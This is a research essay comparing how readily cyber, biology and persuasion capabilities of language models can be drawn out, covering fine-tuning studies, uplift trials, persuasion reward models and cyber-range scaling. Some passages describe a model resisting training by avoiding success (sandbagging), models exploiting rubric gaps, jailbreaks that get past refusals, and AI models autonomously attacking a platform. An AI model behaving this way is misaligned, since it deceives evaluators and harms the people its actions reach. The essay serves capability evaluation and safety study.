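Missing knowledge is harder to fix. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which AI failed to help novices with laboratory work. The models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of practical experience was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which suggests that the older ones may have lacked the necessary knowledge, in which case better prompting would not have drawn it out.

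Reinforcement learning seems to improve reasoning more than knowledge. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small security model trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The second stage added 5.8 to 9.7 points on three tasks that involve analysing threats and software weaknesses. The model's score fell by 2.4 points on one multiple-choice test of security knowledge and rose by half a point on another. An automatic grader can reward a model for using a fact well only if the model has already come across that fact.

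Developers sometimes remove hazardous material from a model's original training data for this reason. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this filtering weakened the targeted abilities of protein models and left other abilities largely intact. Later fine-tuning could sometimes undo the effect, but AISI notes that this often takes far more computing power than removing refusals.

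The gpt-oss results fit this account less well. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet when Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, the two did similarly well on biology after being trained not to refuse. They infer that an attacker might gain little from putting the biology data back. But the two models differ in other ways, and the researchers also say the missing documents might have raised their scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much missing knowledge held gpt-oss back.

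General skill doesn't fully explain cyber ability either, since a model can be a capable general agent and still have a good deal to learn about attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws despite strong general scores. One hypothesis is that Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests, so the training data contained little on the subject. Confirming that would require access to Moonshot's training data.

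### Whether the study isolates the grader

The gpt-oss study is good evidence that easy grading does not guarantee large gains. It is weaker evidence that grading matters less than the other limits, because the biology and cyber models both trained on tasks that were easy to grade, namely questions with known answers and CTFs with known flags. The study does not show what happens when each reward needs a laboratory or a panel of experts. The protocol-debugging result does support the view that graders are not enough, since the model trained on planted mistakes and still fell short of experts.

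The size of the biology gain also depends on the baseline. Much of the gain came from a test on which the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, to obtain answers from competing models on the same test. If they had used a jailbroken gpt-oss as the baseline, the gain from fine-tuning would probably have looked much smaller. Removing refusals does make the model more useful to an attacker, but in a comparison of how well different domains respond to optimisation, it mostly changes the baseline.

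Before any extra cyber training, OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics, science and other problems, many of them easy for a program to check. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the released model probably had little hidden ability left in AI research and software engineering, because its original training covered so many such tasks. The same could be true of hacking, which draws on many of the same skills. A small gain from extra training would then mean that OpenAI had already brought out most of the ability, perhaps because doing so was easy. The small security model in the technical report above, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning on its tasks, gained more.

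This explanation also makes general agent skill less distinct from grading, because developers teach a model to manage its time and use a command line partly by rewarding it for finishing tasks that a program can check. If poor general skill limited gpt-oss on the ranges, more graded training on long tasks might help. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the same model before and after its general training.

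The specialised training also used fairly little data. Wallace and colleagues had 264 CTFs, far fewer tasks than Xiaomi, and some were probably too easy to teach the model anything; OpenAI no longer reports its models' scores on high-school CTFs. By contrast, the model never succeeded on the ranges without hints, so training on them would have required easier intermediate tasks or demonstrations. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data covered cryptography well but included no real-world examples of previously unknown flaws.

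The choice of score may have hidden some improvement. Suppose training doubles the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent:

| Success rate per attempt | Pass@12 before | Pass@12 after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.6% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 21.5% |

On a task the model already solves 30% of the time, training could double its success rate but raise its pass@12 score by little more than one point. An attacker with a single chance on a live network would care a great deal about the added reliability. Pass@12 mainly reflects progress on tasks the model rarely solves.

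Random error makes small gains even harder to detect. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their margins of error span several points, especially in cyber. They describe the margins as 95% intervals, but the calculation they give runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would cover 90%. Either way, the professional CTF result is consistent with both no gain and a modest gain.

The agent set-up was also simple, with a terminal and a browser but no scaffold to pass subtasks to other agents or help the model keep track of a long operation. A better scaffold had helped Turtayev and colleagues a great deal, though on easier CTFs and with more attempts. In the gpt-oss study, the researchers did try having the model pick among its own proposed actions, but that method relies on the model's judgement instead of the flag check. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what a search over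 many scaffolds, scored by the flag, would have found.

One comparison within the study even suggests that the grader matters. In biology, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, which requires no answer key. Using more copies did not improve the score. In cyber, where the flag check identifies any successful attempt, the score kept rising slowly as the model made more attempts. The biology score would almost certainly have risen too if someone with the answer key had picked the best answer each time.

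### METR's review of the method

Outside scrutiny of the method matters because OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding its model safe to release. Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that their results contributed to the decision to release it. In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they replaced that sentence with one saying they believed the release did limited new harm.

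METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release and described the process that October. It saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the same method on o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table lists eight as adopted.

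Several of the changes made the biology test more demanding. METR focused on ProtocolQA, the test of mistakes in published protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of that test, which had overstated how well models did, and reran every model. OpenAI also added the training data with planted protocol mistakes after METR asked for material closer to the test. The biology model's failure to reach expert level is more convincing because of these changes.

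METR counts five of its seven recommendations on elicitation as implemented, including all four it had marked high-urgency. Outside reviewers, including METR, made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI tried a stronger scaffold on the cyber tests but declined a request to use the best of several attempts in all its evaluations, because it expected little gain. That expectation may have been right, but results from all the evaluations would have tested it.

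METR's review had narrow terms. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out building a much larger set of cyber tasks. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the early draft and the final paper, though METR reports that its conclusions did not change. OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not share them. The review therefore gives some assurance about how hard OpenAI tried within a short deadline, but it can't confirm that the model stayed below those thresholds.

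### Evidence from newer models

No developer appears to have published a repeat of the experiment in both domains on a 2026 model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before releasing an open model. It cites, as an example, research that tailored open models for biological and cyber misuse, but its recommendation adds no new results.

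The closest recent evidence supports this view, though it covers only cyber. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how a seven-person team trained open-weight models to what they call leading cyber capability. The team used resettable environments, including CTFs, known vulnerabilities and complete attack tasks. They kept an attempt for training only if running it confirmed the result and a further audit supported it, which left 164,269 attempts. In their view, the main constraints on this kind of work are the cost of such environments, the supply of reliable examples of long tasks, and access to strong models to learn from.

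The result from Li and colleagues makes it hard to treat the small gpt-oss gain as a general limit on cyber training. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned on a stronger model's successful attempts, but those attempts came from part of a set of 264 CTFs. Li and colleagues used far more examples from a much wider range of tasks. Automatic checking let them filter attempts on that scale, though their result also depended partly on the stronger models that produced many of the attempts. Because they didn't train a biology model in the same way, their work can't show which domain would have gained more.

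The zero scores on the cyber ranges also no longer reflect what current models can do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had autonomously attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

More capable models may also deliberately resist elicitation. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses a simulation of the gpt-oss biology set-up to study whether a model could keep itself from learning a dangerous skill by avoiding successful attempts during training. If a model managed this, evaluators would see the same flat scores as they would from a model that lacks the ability.

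To compare grading directly with the other limits, researchers would have to hold those limits fixed. They could remove refusals from one model, give every copy the same tools and tasks, then train some copies with an exact check and others with a slower or less accurate one. Wallace and colleagues changed the domain, the data, the tools and the starting refusal rate together, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the difference in gains.

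## The view that biology and persuasion have usable reward signals too

OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on biology using answer keys and planted mistakes, with no laboratory experiments. People who think cyber differs from biology and persuasion only in degree can cite this as evidence. On this view, computers can easily produce reward signals for biology and persuasion too, and a model can learn from them even though they are less accurate than a flag check.

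### What an approximate grader can do

A selector that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what repeated attempts can achieve, but the calculation behind that limit assumes that every answer either works or fails. Many outcomes in biology and persuasion come in degrees. One protocol yields more than another, and one argument shifts opinion further than another. Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of *r* with true quality, and both follow a bell curve. Someone who makes *n* attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one can expect

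gain in true quality = r × Eₙ

The gain is in standard deviations of true quality, and Eₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Attempts | Perfect grader | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

In this case, extra attempts keep helping without a fixed ceiling, but a poor grader wastes most of them. If the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, a thousand attempts achieve slightly less than four attempts with a perfect grader.

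The formula also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest-scoring attempts as among the rest. It is often weaker there, because the top scores include the answers that benefit most from the grader's mistakes. Training adds to the problem because it can push the model towards kinds of answer nobody considered when testing the grader, whereas selection only picks among answers the model would have given anyway. So a signal's usefulness depends on how well it tracks the real outcome, and on whether it still does after a model has optimised against it.

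### The signals available in biology

The simplest biological grader is an answer key to multiple-choice questions. It doesn't test whether someone can notice a problem, describe it in technical terms and narrow down the possible answers, because an expert has already done this in writing the question. A novice in a laboratory would have to do it alone.

Questions with answer keys also become less useful as models improve. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative, although a harder set still distinguishes between models. Questions that a model always answers correctly are no use for training it either.

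Rubrics can cover more open-ended work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. An agent sees what the scientists knew at a certain point and must decide what to do next. The benchmark then scores its answer against the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so the low score is partly a problem of elicitation.

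The LabBench rubric measures how closely the agent agrees with a decision scientists have already made. Nobody runs the experiment the agent proposes, so it would lose marks for having a better idea than the scientists. The tasks are also scarce, because biologists have to check every one. Twenty tasks are enough for a rough test, but a single training batch in Xiaomi's run used 1,568.

Models can exploit gaps in a rubric. If a troubleshooting rubric gives a mark for naming the true cause of a failed experiment and no penalty for naming false ones, a model can earn the mark by listing every plausible cause. A model trained with reinforcement learning would tend to learn this early, because longer lists would score better from the start. Its marks would rise, but a novice would still have to work through the whole list. The designer can deduct marks for wrong causes or, as in LabBench, make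 the agent commit to one course of action, but each fix addresses only an exploit that someone has noticed.

Evaluators can look for this by keeping some graders out of training. If the training judge's scores rise while those from a second model and a panel of experts do not, the model has probably learned to produce what the training judge rewards without getting better at the task. The second model is a weaker check than the experts because two language models may share biases.

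Planted mistakes are easier to score, and because a language model can plant them, the supply of examples is almost unlimited. But they are limited to mistakes that the test's designer thought of and that are visible in the text. In a real laboratory, the written protocol may be sound while the cells are contaminated or a tube is mislabelled. The person working there also can't assume there is exactly one problem to find.

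Newer tests try to reflect laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built the test because charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. Even so, reading a blurred image correctly does not show that an agent can help someone produce a better one.

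### Where biology is already computation

The biological signal most like a flag check is a score that software computes. Some AI models work on proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and a program can measure how well such a model predicts data it has not seen. The score takes almost no time or money to compute and gives partial credit. It also lets an engineer or a coding agent try one change after another.

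In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to retrain an open biological model on hazardous data that the model's developers had left out for safety. The job took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The retrained model became clearly better at predicting the data it had trained on, but its improvement on separate test data could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

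The result is a proof of concept. The agent could build on published training code that an earlier team of experts had lacked, so comparing their speed directly would be unfair. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model poses little risk, partly because other public models already do better. Predicting sequences well is also different from designing something that works in a living cell. Still, a coding agent did most of the work of optimising a biological model against an automatic score.

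Righetti and colleagues also expect agents to help build new biological models, but they haven't tested this. They point out that three graduate students took four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If a small team can do that by hand, agents that are good at machine-learning engineering might speed it up a lot.

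A program can score a predicted protein structure in seconds only because someone has already determined the real one by experiment. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, the previous version, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on today's hardware. The public database of protein structures that it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Work in biology can look much like work in cyber where such data exist, but elsewhere someone has to produce the data, and better coding agents may not help much. Righetti and colleagues think that data may be a strong bottleneck but are unsure how much this varies between problems.

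Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast with mathematics. Mathematical systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidate solutions have improved on results that had stood for decades, because checking each candidate takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

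Two uplift studies from 2026 suggest how far computer-based tests can be from laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several frontier models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

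Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which favored the novices. Models working alone often did better than novices with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices who could consult models scored 25%. The novices lost some of the information the models could provide, so a test of the model alone would have overstated what these users could do with it.

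*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. On the main measure, completing three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

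Other measures favored the people with AI. They did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group, and they tended to get further through each procedure before stopping. A model that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with a small disadvantage, no effect or a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish, but fewer did. They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

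Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours, and the trial produced one comparison and nine successes. By contrast, the small Linux-hacking model that Normann and colleagues trained received about 24,000 grades in half a day. The trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, but money was not the main obstacle, since one leading biology benchmark cost even more.

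The weeks went into producing something to measure, not into judging the results. Instruments counted cells and measured samples, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. A better model judge would therefore have saved very little time, but automated laboratories might save a lot. Righetti and colleagues suggest that automation could one day let models generate experimental data and learn from it. If that happened cheaply and at scale, biology's reward signals would become much more like cyber's.

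A later analysis of the same trial gives the view more support. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a step that participants could complete entirely at a computer, choosing materials for a later stage. The original analysis had marked 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached that step as correct, but many had asked for several materials that included the right ones. This was the same loophole as the long list of causes, and it appeared without any training. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 went on to use the wrong materials, and another four used the right ones with the wrong method.

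Of the 60 people, 31 were following a faulty plan on their last try, and all of them failed. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of them might have failed anyway. Even so, much of what looked like a lack of practical skill may have been bad advice on a problem that a program could have checked. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded and 17 failed, and a computer-based grader would have missed those 17 failures.

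METR suggests testing every new model on cheap benchmarks and running a laboratory trial perhaps twice a year to find out what the benchmark scores mean. Together, these would give evaluators a rough estimate of *r*, the correlation between the proxy and the real outcome. The estimate would be rough because each trial yields only a few comparisons between models. It would also apply to models that nobody had trained against the benchmark, and the correlation might be lower after such training.

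### What it costs to measure persuasion

In persuasion, the real outcome is easier to reach, because researchers can simply ask people what they think. The difficulty is that opinions vary far more between people than a conversation changes them. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 2-point difference between two prompts on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is

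2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450

Comparing two prompts therefore takes 4,900 people, or 2,450 per group. Detecting a 1-point difference instead of a 2-point one would take four times as many, or 9,800 per group. Searching over ten prompts would take 24,500 people at the 2-point difference, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The search over ten scaffolds on 54 CTFs needed 2,700 attempts, and a program graded all of them.

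Good design reduces the number of people needed. If researchers know each person's opinion beforehand, and it has a correlation of 0.8 with the opinion afterwards, they need only 36% as many people, or about 880 per group. They can also have each person discuss several topics, or drop weak candidates early. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used an elimination tournament to find good human persuaders. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and about the top tenth went on to the main experiment. These finalists shifted opinion by 7.2 points there, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants. Better pay and more practice may explain part of that gap, but the tournament shows that researchers can afford to search for good persuaders using human graders.

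The same study suggests that eliciting persuasive ability may not take much searching. Frontier models prompted to argue from information, with no special training, beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. An evaluator could have found a worrying level of persuasive ability by writing one good prompt and paying for one large survey.

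A program can check some persuasive outcomes exactly, such as whether someone signed a petition or gave money to charity. But it can't determine whether that person would have done so anyway, so researchers still need a control group. Fraudsters hardly have this problem, because few victims would have sent the money unprompted. Fraud may therefore resemble cyber more than political persuasion does, although a person who has seen through a scam can't be reset for another attempt, as a computer can.

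### A model that predicts persuasion

An evaluator can also collect human reactions once and train a model to predict them. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with the UK's AISI in a study published in *Science* in December 2025, in which participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a *reward model*, a version of GPT-4o that read a partial conversation and predicted how much the person's opinion would shift.

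They then used the reward model during new conversations. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Over an average conversation of seven turns, the reward model graded 84 or 140 replies before the participant gave a single final opinion. The researchers pay for the original conversations only once, and each further grade requires only a model call.

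| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model choosing replies, open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, proprietary models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Prompt to argue from information, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

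For open models, adding the reward model increased persuasion more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. It raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is good evidence that a learned reward signal can bring out persuasive ability, and that a group with little computing power could use one.

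The results were weaker for proprietary models, where the reward model added much less than a prompt that anyone could write. The researchers suspect that these models produce more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose between. The reward model also compared only replies written under the same prompt, and the researchers think choosing across prompts would work better. They did not use it for reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to write replies it would otherwise never produce. Their figures probably understate what such a signal can do, but nobody knows by how much.

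Ordinary commercial training had a larger effect than any single row in the table. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between them. A developer may bring out much of an ability before any evaluator tries to, as with general agent training in cyber.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. The information prompt lowered accuracy more. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Lying doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The more persuasive models made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

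A model judge may reward confident prose, and human graders appear to reward a large supply of facts without being able to check them. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. A reward model trained on people's reactions will learn the same preference.

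Some researchers remove human participants altogether. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade another language model. The paper reports that the gains carried over to two models it had not practised on, though it remained weaker than frontier models. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the reward after each turn is the change in a simulated person's belief, and the trained persuader's skill also carried over to unfamiliar simulated people. These set-ups have nearly everything that makes cyber tasks convenient to train on, including resets, parallel copies and a score after every turn.

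But success with several language models doesn't show that people would respond the same way. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) finds that simulated participants changed their minds like their human counterparts only when they started from realistic opinions, and that the match worsened as their starting opinions moved further from the real person's. Anyone using simulated people as graders would have to keep checking them against real ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) sets up one such check, comparing models' judgements of an argument with outcomes that human participants had confirmed.

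### Where the prediction and the influence part

A reward model for persuasion can only learn the outcome its designers recorded. In the 2025 study, that outcome was the opinion participants stated a few minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. An attacker would usually want people to act, to stay persuaded and to listen without being paid.

A model's effect on people's opinions may be a poor predictor of its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlations between the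 two effects were 0.05 and 0.18.

Those correlations come from only 15 and 8 versions of the conversation, so they would have to exceed about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second to be statistically significant. A moderate link could have gone unnoticed. More tellingly, arguing from information about the issue did the most to change opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. A reward model trained on opinions would tend to favour information-heavy replies, so it would produce a model that is good at getting people to sign, but probably not the best one available.

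Effects on opinion also fade. When participants in the study of expert persuaders were contacted again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conversations that change opinions most on the day may not be the ones with the most lasting effect. An evaluator could train a reward model on the later opinions, but each grade would take months, and the model under test would be out of date before the grades arrived.

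People's willingness to have the conversation may matter most. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people in three US states a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey at the end, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

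Exposure explains part of the difference, since only 60% of the people with the covert chatbot ever had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy. Even if the whole effect came from them, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot could raise the subject only in passing, at most once in a conversation. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations. The model could persuade people well enough once they were talking about the subject.

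A reward model trained on paid conversations can't predict whether someone will bring up a topic, or whether a long, fact-filled reply will make them close the window. A company that runs a popular chatbot could measure those things across millions of users, but an outside evaluator has to run a field experiment. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument. After five weeks they found that only a third had, so they added a news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page to start more conversations about economics. An evaluator trying to improve this kind of persuasion step by step would get feedback about once every five weeks.

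## Whether search against an automatic grader raises cyber performance

An evaluator who tests covert persuasion in the field may wait weeks for each result, while a flag check returns one in under a second. The three views differ on how much this difference matters in practice. If the grader is cyber's main advantage, search against a flag check should raise scores substantially, and removing the check should eliminate most of the gain. Small gains would suggest that something else limits performance. If extra computing power helps just as much on tasks without such a check, cyber's advantage is smaller than it appears.

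### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to improve one agent. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, with a scaffold from New York University and 20 turns per attempt. The 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks were high-school CTFs, and the two sets had a similar mix of difficulty. The researchers compared the methods at a budget of eight hours on an H100 data-centre GPU, and put the cost of those hours at under $36.

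| Method | What the flag check does | Usable with one attempt at the real target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Shows when to stop | No | Clear gain that shrinks with each extra attempt |
| Longer attempts | Shows when to stop | Yes | Clear gain until the agent starts repeating itself |
| Prompt refinement | Shows that the last prompt failed | No | Largest gain within the budget |
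| Self-training | Picks the training examples | Yes | Better on test tasks after light training |
| Scaffold search | Ranks the scaffolds | Yes | Better scaffolds, with large swings along the way |

Prompt refinement adds only one model call to each retry. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record of what the agent did and rewrites the task description for the next attempt. The flag check shows only that the attempt failed, so all other information for the rewrite comes from that record.

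Training the agent on its own 33 successful attempts for five passes improved its performance on test tasks, whether it had one try or ten. Training for ten passes made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries.

The reported gain of more than 40% is relative to a baseline of 58%, so the best method solved at least 81% of the test tasks. But the baseline measures a single attempt, while the researchers scored resettable environments by pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Part of the gain therefore comes from allowing more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, two attempts by the unmodified agent would solve 1 − 0.42² = 82% of them. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the agent would need more than two, but much of the improvement probably comes from the extra attempts. Prompt refinement still beat the same number of plain attempts,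 which is the fairer comparison.

The test tasks were also easy. Turtayev and colleagues had already hand-built a scaffold that solved 81 of 85 similar CTFs with a different model. The Princeton experiments show that an attacker without expertise can automate some of that work for a few dollars, but not that automatic search goes further than a skilled person would. Repeated and longer attempts also helped on two harder sets, one of 200 university-level CTFs and one of 40 CTFs from other competitions, but Wallace and colleagues later gained very little from similar methods on professional CTFs.

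### Longer attempts in 2026

Until late 2025, giving an agent more time on a cyber task rarely changed the result, because many models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was changing. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt and let them summarize their earlier work so they could keep going. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any attempt succeeded.

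Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Each doubling of the budget also doubles the cost, but the cost stays low. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and no more than $60.

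Cyber ranges show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget and did not level off. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator.

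Better models raised performance more than larger token budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, almost six times as many. A tenfold increase in budget multiplied the number of steps by at most 1.6. This fits the view that general skill limits cyber performance more than the amount of search does, although the two work together. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and no model completed the corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

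Testing a model with a small token budget can also understate how dangerous it is. AISI estimates that a leading model with 2.5 million tokens succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it succeeds at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

These results show the effect of extra computing power, but not how much of the benefit depends on a grader. An agent in a long cyber attempt learns mostly from the output of its own commands. It doesn't need anyone to check a flag to see that a password worked or a program crashed.

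### The same tasks with and without a grader

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI's science of evaluation team, is the closest thing to a controlled test. It covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five non-cyber benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

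In half of the attempts, the software replied "Your answer has been saved" to every answer, right or wrong, and the model had to decide whether to refine the answer or try something else. In the other half, the model learned whether each answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, received a partial score. Everything else stayed the same.

The table gives the gain from the first submission to the highest success rate reached, in percentage points.

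| Benchmark | Type of task | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 9.3 | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 8.4 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software changes | 12.7 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.2 |

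Only the effects on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were statistically significant. The table shows a larger difference for TerminalBench than for SWE-Bench Pro, but the TerminalBench agents with feedback started from a slightly lower success rate than those without it. By the end, both groups had solved nearly the same share of tasks. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

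Feedback therefore helped most on a written exam, which the simplest version of the case for cyber would not predict. A plausible reason is that the models took the exam without tools, so they could learn that an answer was wrong only from the grader. An agent that writes software can run it and see the errors, so it already has much of the information the grader would provide.

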